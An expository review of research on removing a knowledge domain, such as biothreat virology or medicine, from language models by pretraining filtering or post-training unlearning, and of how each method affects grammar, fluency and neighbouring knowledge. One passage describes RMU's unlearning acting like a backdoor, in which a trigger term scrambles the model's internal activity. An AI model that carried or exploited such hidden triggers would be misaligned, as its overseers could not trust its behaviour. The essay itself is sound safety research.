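Filtering out a subject weakens a model's grasp of that subject's typical patterns more than the loss of their own examples would suggest, because the filter also removes closely related patterns. A tenth of the uses of "present with" plus a symptom remained after filtering, so with support of 0.15 its probability would fall from 0.90 to 0.66. But removing the medical texts would also remove most uses of related phrases, such as "complain of" plus a symptom. If that reduced support by 63%, as losing related positions did in chess, the probability would fall to 0.57. This calculation is only illustrative, but Misra and Mahowald's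 models also did worse when their training data lacked the patterns related to a rare phrase as well as the phrase itself.

Large models have some protection because they train on so much text. Patil and colleagues trained on 83 million tokens. In 15 trillion tokens, a phrase that occurs once in every 10 million would appear 1.5 million times, and a filter that removed 90% of those uses would leave 150,000. That is probably enough for a model to learn the phrase, though perhaps not as well as one trained on all the examples. In chess, losing 90% of the practice caused about the same lag in models with 3 billion parameters as in models with 10 million.

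## What is lost when a domain is filtered out before training?

Filtering is the cleanest way to test whether a model needs a domain's text to learn language. Researchers train two models the same way, one on all the text and one on text without the domain, and alter neither afterward. Apart from chance variation between training runs, any difference must come from the missing text. The main experiments so far have removed biology or medicine, and the researchers were looking for lost knowledge more than lost grammar.

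### Removing documents about pathogens

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion came from about 410 million English web documents. The last 50 billion, used in a stage called annealing, included more scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and examples of instructions. To build a filter, they used another language model to compile a list of 6,178 technical terms, such as "phlebovirus" and "viral assembly", from 15,231 papers related to biological threats. They then deleted the roughly 34.5 million web documents that contained two or more of these terms.

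The strong filter applied the same rule during annealing. The weak filter was more selective at that stage. It used a classifier to find which flagged documents were really about the subject and replaced those with harmless ones, so that the model still saw about as much science.

Both filters removed a lot of text that had nothing to do with weapons. On a labeled test set, the list of terms caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. Even the classifier removed a report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic and a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short. The filtered models were therefore trained without some ordinary prose about business and sports, as well as without the virology, so the experiment is a slightly harsher test of general language than it would be with a precise filter.

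The table shows the percentage of correct answers on five tests. PIQA covers everyday physical tasks, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most plausible continuation of an ordinary scene. The WMDP-Bio scores are for a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and guessing scores about 25%. The scores from before annealing come from *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the documentation that EleutherAI, one of the research groups behind the project, published with the models.

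| Test | Unfiltered, before annealing | Strong filter, before annealing | Unfiltered, finished | Weak filter, finished | Strong filter, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 36.06 | 25.65 | 36.34 | 26.77 | 24.44 |
| MMLU | 42.80 | 43.46 | 44.92 | 44.82 | 43.21 |
| PIQA | 79.05 | 79.27 | 76.44 | 76.88 | 75.73 |
| LAMBADA | 63.03 | 60.82 | 47.08 | 54.05 | 47.29 |
| HellaSwag | 56.06 | 56.53 | 55.75 | 55.78 | 55.90 |

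Scores on the forget domain fell to about the level of guessing, but scores elsewhere changed little. The finished models' HellaSwag scores are within 0.2 points of one another, and their PIQA scores are within 1.2. This is strong evidence against the idea that removing any body of knowledge damages the whole model. It does not help decide between the usage-based view and the separate-modules view, because both tests describe everyday situations in words and patterns that are common outside biology.

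MMLU scores fell by 1.7 points with the strong filter and by 0.1 with the weak one. Some of that loss may be intended, since the full exam includes virology. Removing more text also didn't consistently lower the score more. Another filter removed only 0.94% of the web documents but lowered MMLU by 0.8 points, while the weak filter removed about nine times as many and hardly lowered it. Differences of a point or so could easily be chance variation between training runs.

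O'Brien and colleagues also plotted separate MMLU results for school and college biology and for the 53 subjects outside biology. They give no figures for either group, but describe the effects on general ability as minor and report no apparent overall loss outside biology. An average over 53 subjects could hide some damage. The group includes anatomy, clinical knowledge and two medical subjects, and if those four each fell by ten points and every subject counted equally, the average would fall by less than 0.8 points.

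The LAMBADA scores are the only sign that filtering might have harmed reading in general. Before annealing, the strongly filtered model scored 2.2 points below the unfiltered one, and a more selectively filtered model scored 2.5 points below it. LAMBADA has thousands of passages, so the choice of passages alone would not usually produce gaps that large, but each score comes from a single training run. Annealing then lowered the unfiltered model's score by 16 points and erased its lead. The weakly filtered model's seven-point lead after annealing is no more reliable, because a later experiment in the same paper reports 51.87% for the unfiltered model, which would cut the lead to about two points. The mixture of documents used in annealing evidently affects LAMBADA scores far more than the missing biology does.

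None of these benchmarks uses minimal pairs or tests the model's writing. Writing would have been hard to compare anyway because, according to EleutherAI, the models have had no chatbot training and often fall into repetition. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may have effects that standard benchmarks don't detect.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic also filtered pretraining documents in 2025, using a classifier. Rathi and Radford cite this study and one by O'Brien and colleagues as evidence that document filtering is highly effective at suppressing knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

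### Reading about an unfamiliar subject

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model that never learned virology could still read about it. They had Anthropic's Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers on biological threats. Each question had to be hard for a nonexpert without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given them.

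A model has to follow dense scientific prose to find an answer in an abstract from the domain it lacks, so success is good evidence that it can still handle syntax and general vocabulary there. But it doesn't need to understand every technical word. Anyone who reads "She glorphed their lividar" can answer "What did she glorph?", and a question that is trivial for a nonexpert may require little more understanding than that. Many of the technical words probably also appeared in the filtered models' training data, since the filter kept any document that contained only one listed term.

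O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the gap remains because the best answers combine the abstract with background knowledge. A weaker grasp of the vocabulary could also produce it. Questions about usage would help distinguish the two explanations. For example, a model could read a passage about a laboratory and choose between inoculating a dish *with* bacteria and *against* them.

### Removing medical words

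Deleting documents about a subject leaves passing mentions of it in other documents, and a model can learn from those too. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English web pages, a few of which contained snippets of French, and the model picked up basic French. Rathi and Radford give this as one reason to filter individual tokens instead of whole documents. Only about 23% of the documents in their training text, a collection of educational web pages, contained no medical tokens, so dropping every page with a medical token would remove about 77% of the documents.

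To label tokens, Rathi and Radford chose about 600 features of an existing model, Gemma 2, that respond to medical content. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighboring tokens that activated at least one. They used the labels to train a small classifier, which they ran over the training text. Its labels differed from the original ones on about 11% of tokens, so the filter let some medical text through and blocked some ordinary text.

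The study compared three kinds of filtering. Document filtering dropped whole pages. Loss masking left medical tokens in the text but didn't train the model to predict them, so the model could still learn something about them when they were context for other words. Token removal masked the loss too, but also replaced each medical token with a placeholder so the model never saw it. The study's definition of medicine includes symptoms, treatments, physiology and virology, but not psychology, public health, wellness or pregnancy.

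Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the loss of medical ability as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same medical loss

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. Under the usual training recipe, parameters and training text grow together, so compute rises roughly with the square of the number of parameters. By that rule, the 1.8-billion-parameter model with token removal predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 21 million parameters, and the document-filtered model does about as well as an unfiltered one with 330 million.

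A slowdown of 7,000 sounds more drastic than the change in loss behind it, because loss falls slowly as compute rises. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −α, then:

filtered loss ÷ unfiltered loss = slowdown^α

With an α of 0.05, chosen only for illustration, medical loss would be about 56% higher after token removal and 19% higher after document filtering.

The slowdown increased with model size, much as Marosi and Antal found that corpus support declined in better models. Filtering was about ten times less effective when it began 40% of the way through training, presumably because the model had already learned a good deal of medicine by then.

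These results don't show whether grammar suffered, because Rathi and Radford removed tokens unrelated to medicine from their medical test text. They measured how well a model predicts words like *catheter* and largely ignored the *was* and *with* around them. Measuring loss on those ordinary words in medical papers would test the usage-based view more directly. If a filtered model matched an unfiltered one at predicting *with* in other text but predicted it badly after "She presented", it would have lost a pattern of English along with medical facts.

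Outside medicine, token filtering slightly lowered biology scores on MMLU and had no effect on other sciences or on subjects outside science. The usage-based view predicts this pattern, but we would expect it anyway, since medical pages teach biology as well as English.

Rathi and Radford also varied how strictly they filtered, removing from 3% to 50% of all tokens, in models of up to 521 million parameters. When both methods removed the same amount of medical knowledge, token filtering did less harm to biology than document filtering did. Stricter filters also raised the loss on nonmedical text, but a filter that removes half of all tokens removes far more than medicine, so we would expect a general decline from having less to learn from.

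### Losing fluency on one subject

The filtered models scored at about the level of guessing on exams for American medical licensing and for entry to Indian medical schools. Their written answers are more informative about language. Rathi and Radford gave the 1.8-billion-parameter models chatbot training and asked them health questions that people commonly search for. Claude then judged each answer's correctness, relevance and coherence. The researchers told Claude to count an answer as coherent if it sounded like normal English sentences, even if it made no logical sense.

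Token filtering greatly reduced the coherence, relevance and correctness of the model's answers. Rathi and Radford write in their text that the answers were four times less coherent and relevant and ten times less correct, but their caption to the chart of the same results gives a factor of three for coherence and relevance and up to twenty for correctness. The two sets of figures may refer to different kinds of token filtering. Even a factor of three is large. If it compares the shares of answers that passed, at most a third of the filtered model's answers counted as coherent, because the unfiltered model's share cannot exceed 100%. Document filtering had a milder effect.

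The same models wrote only very slightly worse than the unfiltered model on other subjects. Rathi and Radford tested them in a single training run, using about 3,000 general, non-medical instructions from a collection called Alpaca, which they chose because its sentences are similar in structure to the health questions. A model can therefore lose much of its fluency on one subject and keep nearly all of it on others, and benchmarks that avoid the filtered subject would not detect the loss.

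It is less clear whether the filtered models became less fluent because their grammar got worse. One wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria", which is false but has the right plural verb, and then kept repeating the word *bacteria*. Rathi and Radford also publish answers to five randomly chosen questions, including ten answers from token-filtered models. Agreement and word order are almost always right in those ten, and the problems are mostly repetition and nonsense. An account of botulism, for example, keeps returning to "cell division". When a model cannot predict the next word well, it may give the highest probability to words it has just used. A judge could reasonably call the result unnatural English even if every clause is grammatical.

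Sentence frames survive filtering particularly well. In one answer, an arterial thrombus (a blood clot) is "a type of infection that affects the heart and liver". The frame "X is a type of Y that affects Z" is intact, but the nouns are wrong. Pinker would expect this if filtering had removed part of the lexicon but left the grammatical rules intact. Usage-based linguists would expect it too, because encyclopedic writing on every subject uses that frame.

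The answers show a few signs of damage to the grammar of individual words. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the document-filtered model and the token-removal model both write "a Covid", as if it were a countable noun like *cold*. The unfiltered model doesn't, but it makes the same kind of mistake in another answer, where it writes "a lung cancer". "A Covid" may be an example of the word-specific trouble that White and Arase found with rare words, but a handful of answers is too few to show how often it happens.

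Words with several senses fit the usage-based prediction most clearly. In the unfiltered model's output, a cold starts with a sore throat and a runny nose. All three filtered models instead bring in low temperatures, and the token-removal model's output describes a cold as involving "a lack of heat, usually below 10°C". When asked whether diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, can be corrected, the same model discusses therapy in terms of empathy and then offers a revised version of the user's text. It seems to have taken *therapy* as psychotherapy and *corrected* as editing, both of which remained in its training data. The loss-masked model also falls back on subjects it did learn about, attributing botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media.

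The models seem to have lost fluency mainly because they lacked medical vocabulary and the knowledge that goes with it, and much less because they had seen fewer examples of general grammar. The document filter flagged 18% of pages, and only about half the tokens on those pages were medical, so it removed a lot of ordinary English from medical writing that token filtering mostly kept. If the models had needed that English to write fluently about medicine, document filtering should have done more harm than token filtering. It did less, probably because it left more medical words in other documents.

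### Recognizing a subject without knowing it

A filtered model's internal activity still differs between medical text and other text. Rathi and Radford trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes this activity as input, to separate medical tokens from others. The probe performed only slightly worse on filtered models than on unfiltered ones, and the gap was smaller for larger models.

In models with 61 million parameters, probes had much more trouble with the finer distinction between neurology and infectious disease after token filtering than after document filtering or no filtering. The token-filtered models were roughly in the position of Putnam, who could not tell an elm from a beech. Rathi and Radford offer a simpler explanation, that the models had learned to separate tokens they had trained on from tokens they had not. If so, a model could recognize medical words just because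 they were unfamiliar, without having learned what they have in common.

Even this crude recognition helped with refusal training. Rathi and Radford trained the chatbots to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The token-filtered model then refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more general questions. The document-filtered model refused general questions almost as often as health questions.

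Earlier work had suggested the opposite. Shayne Longpre and colleagues, among others, found that models trained on less toxic text were worse at identifying toxic language. Rathi and Radford argue that the tasks differ, because a model that has seen little abuse has still seen the words used in abuse in other contexts, so it can't rely on unfamiliar tokens to recognize an insult.

O'Brien and colleagues draw a related distinction between knowledge and propensities, such as a tendency to be abusive. They suspect that filtering works well against scientific knowledge because it is precise and comes from a small share of documents, whereas a model can be abusive without such precise knowledge. Common grammar should also survive filtering, because agreement and word order, like the words in an insult, occur in documents on every subject.

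## What is lost when a domain is unlearned after training?

An unlearned model has already learned English from the full training set, whereas a filtered model has to learn it from fewer texts. The unlearned model can lose competence in English only through the changes developers make to erase the domain, and how much it loses depends heavily on the unlearning algorithm.

### Gradient ascent

Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, give the objective of GradDiff, which pairs gradient ascent on forget texts with ordinary training on a sample of what the model should keep (the retain set), as:

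objective = −a × (loss on forget set) + b × (loss on retain set)

At each step, the algorithm computes this quantity for a few examples from each set and changes the weights to reduce it. The constants *a* and *b* set the balance between forgetting and keeping. One variant adds a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions on retained text.

Gradient ascent causes trouble because it reverses the sign of the training loss, which has no upper limit. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the token's probability, so the algorithm can always reduce its objective further by making the forget texts less probable. Ordinary training slows down on its own because each step raises the correct token's score, the number that the network converts into a probability, in proportion to 1 − p, which shrinks toward zero as the model becomes confident. Gradient ascent lowers the score in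 proportion to the same factor, which is 0.1 when the token's probability is 0.9 but 0.99 when it is 0.01. The algorithm therefore lowers scores most strongly for tokens it has already made improbable.

Gradient ascent on a forget text also makes its ordinary words less probable. A model that had never read about viruses would still give *the* a high probability after "The virus spreads through", but gradient ascent keeps lowering the probability past that level. Training on the retain set pushes the other way, since those texts also contain *the*. But the retain loss cannot fall below zero, while the forget term can fall without limit, so a long enough run can keep reducing the combined loss even as the model gets worse at predicting the retained text.

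### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO) builds in a limit by comparing the model with its original self. For each answer in the forget set, it computes:

r = answer's probability now ÷ answer's probability before unlearning

objective = (2/β) × ln(1 + r^β)

As r approaches zero, so does the objective, and further forgetting gains almost nothing. Taking the derivative shows that each NPO step is a gradient ascent step multiplied by a weight:

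weight = 2r^β ÷ (1 + r^β)

At the start r is 1, so the weight is 1 and the two methods are identical. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025) set β to 0.1 in *Erasing Without Remembering*. With that value, if unlearning has halved the probability of every token in a 20-token answer, r is about one in a million and the weight is 0.4. If every token has fallen to a tenth of its original probability, the weight is 0.02 and the push has nearly stopped.

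This is why a model collapses more slowly under NPO, but it does not make NPO more selective. The weight applies to the whole answer, so NPO still lowers the probability of *the* along with that of the name or date it is meant to erase, though it stops sooner.

### Representation misdirection

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on a model's internal activity instead of its output probabilities. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, write its objective as:

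objective = forget term + α × retain term

forget term = Σ ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

retain term = Σ ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

Here h(t) is the activity in an intermediate layer at token t, and h₀(t) is the original model's activity at the same place. Developers draw a random direction u once and choose a length c, which together define a single target point. Training then moves the activity for every token of a forget text toward that point and keeps the activity for every token of a retained text near its original value. RMU's forget term is zero once the activity reaches the target, so it does not push the activity any further.

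*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) illustrates the effect with a model that should forget that one person's father was a florist and mother a game developer. If the activity for every token reaches the target, the later layers cannot tell *father* from *mother*, so the model has to give the same answer for both parents or no answer. For the same reason, those layers cannot tell a singular subject from a plural one. RMU could therefore severely damage a model's English on virology while barely affecting it on other topics.

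The results also vary a lot between models, so an unlearning method that is safe for one may damage another. Atil and colleagues multiplied a measure of forgetting by the retained MMLU score, correcting both for guessing. RMU raised this product from 0.28 to 0.40 in a Mistral model, but hardly changed it in Llama, Qwen and Olmo models of similar size. A version that adapts the length c scored 0.00 on Mistral, and the paper's own variant scored 0.00 on Llama, which implies that MMLU had fallen to about the level of guessing in both cases.

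### How badly language can collapse

The worst damage on record comes from older experiments on small models. In *Large Scale Knowledge Washing*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried to erase thousands of facts at once from GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The methods they tested included SeUL, which reverses the training loss only on chosen spans of text, and their own method, LAW, which directly edits the weights of a few layers. Afterward they measured the model's log perplexity (the same thing as loss) on 1,000 educational web pages and its average accuracy on LAMBADA, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, a school science test.

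| Facts removed | Number GPT2-XL knew | Loss after SeUL | Loss after LAW | Average accuracy after SeUL | Average accuracy after LAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.66 | 2.66 | 51% | 51% |
| zsRE | 1,212 | 2.69 | 2.68 | 49% | 51% |
| CounterFactual | 3,680 | 10.82 | 2.73 | 36% | 49% |
| Wikipedia | 26,896 | 96.95 | 2.75 | 16% | 48% |

GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a model that gave each token the same probability would have a loss of ln 50,257, or 10.82. After SeUL removed the CounterFactual facts, GPT2-XL predicted web text no better than such a model would. A loss of 96.95 is far worse, and means that the model gave the token that actually came next a typical probability of about 10⁻⁴², as we would expect from an objective with no lower limit. The accuracy of 16% is about what a model would get by guessing on the two multiple-choice tests and failing every LAMBADA passage.

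SeUL targets only selected spans of a forget text, but sparing the ordinary words is not enough to protect them. The model uses the same weights to predict facts and everything else, and the effects of thousands of unbounded updates to those weights accumulate. A larger model size helped limit the damage for a while. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was almost unharmed on the CounterFactual facts, but its loss rose from 2.31 to 121.94 on the Wikipedia set.

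LAW treats a layer as a memory that turns inputs into outputs. To avoid collapse, it looks for the weight change that most disturbs the outputs for the targeted facts while keeping the disturbance on ordinary text below a fixed limit. On CounterFactual, with a limit of 0.1, the model kept 43% of the known facts and its average accuracy was 51%. With a limit of 0.5, it kept only 2% of the facts, but accuracy dropped to 39%. On the Wikipedia set, the loss barely moved, but the model could still answer 19% of the questions. LAW therefore kept GPT2-XL fluent partly because it removed less of the targeted knowledge.

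### Fluency in newer models

Repetition is one sign of failing fluency. In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured repetition in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model after making it forget facts about famous people. Their fluency score is the entropy of the two- and three-word sequences in the model's answers, which falls when the model repeats phrases. The original model scored 706.6, and NPO lowered that to 693.1. RULE, a reinforcement learning method, lowered it to 641.5 with one training algorithm but only to 702.0 with another. Xu and colleagues' own method, KARU, scored 717.7 and 707.7 with the same two algorithms.

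They take KARU's high entropy scores as a sign that its output had not become ungrammatical, but the scores can't show this, since a string of random words would also have very high entropy. The scores do show that none of these methods left the model repeating the same few phrases.

Xu and colleagues also found that unlearning mainly changed predictions of the tokens that carry the fact, such as the title in "Stephen King's first published novel is *Carrie*", and changed predictions of the rest of the sentence much less. This is fairly good evidence that today's models can still predict ordinary words after unlearning, even when those words appear in the forget set.

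They don't survive entirely, however. Farashah and colleagues trained Aya, a multilingual model, on question-and-answer profiles of 200 invented authors in ten languages, then had it unlearn two of these authors in one language at a time. Perplexity on general web text rose every time. Averaged across the ten languages, it rose by 0.55 after unlearning in English and by 1.44 after unlearning in Farsi. Web pages contain no facts about invented authors, so the model must have become slightly worse at predicting unrelated text.

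In six of the ten cases, the language most harmed was the one Farashah and colleagues had used for unlearning. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for retained facts. Models sometimes did worse on these facts in the language of unlearning, but the changes in other languages were generally small and followed no consistent pattern. If unlearning had erased the facts, we would expect the model to miss them in every language. Perhaps it damages the model's ability to retrieve a fact in a particular language, which would in a sense be damage to language. But models may also store some facts separately for each language, in which case the same result would follow without any harm to language.

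Of the factors Farashah and colleagues tested, similarity of syntax best predicted how far forgetting spreads from one language to another. This fits usage-based linguistics, because it suggests that a model's knowledge is tied to the sentence patterns in which it learned it. I would treat the result with some caution, because languages with similar syntax often share vocabulary and history as well.

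### Damage fades with distance

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how far the damage spreads within one language. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subject clusters and drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. After unlearning each set, they tested the model on that set, on other passages from the same cluster and on passages from the other nine clusters. For gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B, they also wrote a multiple-choice quiz from the passages.

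| Passages tested | Perplexity, as a multiple of the original | Quiz accuracy before | Quiz accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5.20 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same subject | 3.80 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other subjects | 2.42 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

The damage is greatest in the forget set and declines as text becomes less related to it. Even on unrelated passages, perplexity more than doubled, which adds about 0.88 nats to the loss on each token, while quiz accuracy dropped by less than three points. The model seems to have become much worse at predicting the text without losing many of the facts in it. Unrelated passages share mostly ordinary English with the forget set, so some of the extra loss may well fall on common words and patterns. Su and colleagues did not separate the loss by type of word, which would have shown whether it does.

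These figures come from gradient ascent with no retain set, the harshest method Su and colleagues tried. NPO and UNDIAL, which trains the model on an adjusted version of its own predictions, multiplied perplexity by only 1.05 to 1.65 even on the forget set. The damage started much lower but still declined with distance. They could also predict much of the pattern before unlearning. The best single predictor was the distance between the forget and test passages in a numerical map of their meanings.

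Xu and colleagues found the same decline when they measured distances inside the model. Accuracy fell most on retained questions whose internal representations lay closest to the forget set. They avoided part of this loss by training the model more often on the nearest retained questions during unlearning. The score on neighboring facts rose from 61.6 to 67.7 with one training algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with the other, and the amount forgotten hardly changed.

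Unlearning one fact can also weaken related facts. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) made a model unlearn "The capital of France is Paris". They compared the resulting weight changes with those that unlearning other facts would produce, and concluded that the procedure also unlearned "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. *Paris* can be made less likely by removing the fact, but also by weakening what the model has learned about the meaning of *capital*, or about the kind of noun that should follow *is*. An algorithm that uses only the probability of *Paris* does not favor removing the fact over the other changes.

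Their remedy is to find the directions of internal activity that many texts share and remove them before computing each update, so that only what is specific to the fact remains. This let them unlearn dangerous biology from Llama 3.1 8B while stopping as soon as the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. Under the same limit, the older methods they compared lowered accuracy on the dangerous questions by at most one percentage point. The success of their method suggests that knowledge of *capital* and *is* can be separated from knowledge of Paris.

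*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) argues more generally that the model's predictions on a retained example change to the extent that the example lines up with the direction in which the forget examples push the model. Part of the harm comes from bad targets, since gradient ascent and random labels both push the model toward answers that a model trained without the forget set would never give. The paper replaces these targets with the predictions of a small model trained only on retained neighbors of the forget examples, which greatly reduced the local damage. Its experiments used pictures, but the idea also applies to the earlier example of *the*, where the right target is whatever a model trained without material on viruses would predict.

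An average over all the retained data can hide damage to part of it. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, therefore split the retained data into an adjacent part and a remote part. If a classifier has to forget toxic comments about a minority group, harmless comments about the same group are adjacent. When they used a standard method to repair performance on the adjacent part, the average loss on the forget set stayed the same, but accuracy on it rose, because the model relearned the forget examples that most resembled the repaired ones and got worse at the rest. They had to add a penalty to keep the whole distribution of losses on the forget set from shifting.

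### Harmless questions with the wrong word in them

Unlearning can also damage a model's answers to ordinary questions that mention a term from the forget domain. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) took MMLU questions and replaced one wrong answer in each with "SARS-CoV-2". The new option was usually absurd, so the questions should have become easier if anything, and the original model's accuracy generally rose. But the same change lowered the accuracy of the model unlearned with RMU by 28% (apparently percentage points), to near the level of guessing.

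*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) compares this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. RMU trains the model to scramble its internal activity whenever it processes forget text. The model cannot distinguish whether a term like SARS-CoV-2 is the subject of the question or an irrelevant option, so the term triggers the scrambling in both cases. On this account, the model still has the knowledge and grammar it needs to answer, but the scrambling prevents it from using them.

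Other unlearning methods fail differently. Thaker and colleagues asked about two invented authors in one prompt, when the model was supposed to have forgotten one and remembered the other. A model retrained without the forgotten author answered incorrectly about that author but named the other correctly. A model trained to decline questions about the forgotten author refused to answer either question. A model trained with gradient ascent, usually the crudest method, handled the paired questions about as well as single ones, although its answers were worse to begin with.

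The problem persists even in *RA²* (2026), which presents a method designed to protect knowledge close to the forget set. With the method's full retain set, the model scored 56.6% on ordinary MMLU but 41.8% on a test of forget-adjacent questions that draws on WMDP and MMLU. Some of that gap may reflect a difference in difficulty between the tests rather than damage.

### What standard scores leave out

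Most of the reassuring evidence about unlearning consists of overall MMLU scores. Thaker and colleagues reproduce the results that RMU's creators reported after making Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, unlearn dangerous biology and cyberattack skills. MT-Bench, in the last row, grades open-ended conversation out of ten.

| Test | Original model | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 63.7 | 31.2 |
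| MMLU virology | 52.4 | 25.9 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 | 49.0 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 | 7.10 |

The model's MMLU total fell by only one point, but it lost all its knowledge of ordinary virology. Its score also fell by 20 points in computer security and about five in college biology. Newer methods show the same contrast. In Xu and colleagues' tests, NPO lowered the MMLU score only from 63.3 to 62.8, but lowered the score on facts neighboring the forgotten ones from 87.6 to 72.1. The MMLU score is also easy to preserve. When *RA²* cut its retain set from 500 Wikipedia examples to 25, repeated more often, the score fell only from 56.6% to 56.0%.

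Multiple-choice tests also don't require the model to write anything. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) took keywords from forget texts, had another model write harmless questions around them, and dropped any question that could be answered from those texts. For example, a bomb recipe that involves mixing two substances might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. A language model then graded the answers from 1 to 10. Before RMU, Zephyr averaged 7.8 on 105 such questions, and none of its answers got a 1. After RMU, it averaged 4.5, and 45.7% of its answers got a 1, usually because they were incomplete or gibberish. Its score on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, fell only from 58.5% to 57.4%.

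Ko and colleagues used three other methods to remove just 50 harmful examples from a Mistral model, and 31.7% to 75.2% of the answers received the lowest grade, depending on the method. A version of NPO did best and a version of gradient ascent did worst, as their formulas would suggest. The RMU model could not produce a coherent answer when asked how virology relates to molecular biology, medicine and biochemistry. A model that has forgotten virology should at least be able to say in a sentence that it can't answer, though reasonable people could disagree about whether it should be able to answer that question.

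The most quoted figure from this work is that 98.7% of one group of questions got the lowest grade. Ko and colleagues built that group by training a second model to find questions that would make the unlearned model fail, and they kept only the ones that did, so the figure is little evidence of how often an ordinary user would encounter such failures. For RMU, the search mostly found questions similar in meaning to those written from the forget texts, even though it wasn't restricted to them. That fits the other evidence that RMU's damage stays fairly close to the domain.

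The damage was harder to repair than to find. To repair it, Ko and colleagues added the questions the model had failed to the retain set of one of the gradient ascent methods and repeated the unlearning from the start. Over three rounds, the share of harmless questions with the lowest grade fell from 38.5% to 8.1%, rose to 65.2%, then fell to 27.6%.

As with Rathi and Radford's filtered models, a low grade may reflect nonsensical sentences rather than faulty grammar, so gibberish answers don't prove that unlearning destroys grammar near the forget domain.

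### The missing grammar test

No published study appears to have run BLiMP, or any similar grammar test, on a model before and after removing a knowledge domain, whether by filtering or by unlearning. This is strange, because Warstadt and colleagues recommended BLiMP for tracking changes in models' grammatical knowledge, and running it takes little compute. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of models, already includes it.

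The closest substitutes for a test of grammar test wording instead. Peleg and colleagues found that unlearning the *Challenger* disaster badly hurt answers to harmless questions with the same sentence structure as the forget questions. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses generic phrasing from forget-set answers to probe models that handle both text and images, and reports preliminary evidence of knowledge holes. In both cases, a model could fail because familiar wording triggers the behavior it learned during unlearning, even if its knowledge of that wording is intact.

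The standard BLiMP sentences would detect a general collapse like GPT2-XL's, but they would probably miss RMU's effects, because they are about everyday things such as cats, trucks and casseroles, and RMU scrambles a model's activity mainly on text that resembles the forget set. A better test would use the same grammatical contrast in everyday sentences and in sentences that resemble the forget set. For example, it could check whether a model that still prefers "are" to "is" in "The dogs in the yard are asleep" also does so in "The viruses in the sample are inactive".

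## Does damage grow when a domain shares structure with other knowledge?

Unlearning does the most harm to knowledge close to the forget domain. The reason may be *entanglement*, the degree to which two domains share representations, pathways or parameters inside a model. If virology and immunology use the same parts of a network, changing those parts to erase one should damage the other. Usage-based linguists, who think words and patterns are kept in a single store, would expect a lot of sharing. But neighboring subjects are alike in many ways, so a link between closeness and damage doesn't show that shared structure causes the damage.

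### Closeness and cause

The link between shared structure and damage is well established. For *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) had a language model write about 353,000 multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia articles at various distances from the topics in WMDP-Bio. They then tested eight unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and all eight lowered accuracy most on questions close to those topics. *GONE* (2026) reports the same tendency for individual facts in Llama 3 and Mistral models. After unlearning, the probability of the right answer differed by about 10% between the retained facts most similar to the forgotten ones and those least similar.

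Besides entanglement, an unlearned model may do worse on a question close to the forget domain because answering it requires some of the knowledge that developers wanted to remove. A question about the anthrax bacterium may be an example, and a model trained on filtered data might also do worse on it. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* controls for this by comparing each unlearned model with one retrained without the forget examples. When an image classifier unlearned the handwritten digit 9, the digits whose representations were closest to 9 lost the most accuracy relative to the retrained model.

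The same paper proves a version of this for linear regression. If gradient ascent removes one example, the extra error on a retained example is roughly proportional to the square of the overlap between the two, so half the overlap means a quarter of the extra error. The proof shows how entanglement could cause damage, but overlap is almost the only way that removal could cause damage in such a simple model, while a language model has many others.

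Rinberg and colleagues also found that the damage curve for one unlearning method was nearly identical in four families of models, and that the curve for RMU was nearly identical in two. They concluded that the pattern depends on the method, not the model. This seems to count against entanglement, but the models were all trained in the ordinary way on large amounts of mostly English text, so they could easily be entangled to about the same degree. To find out whether entanglement matters, researchers need models that differ in it.

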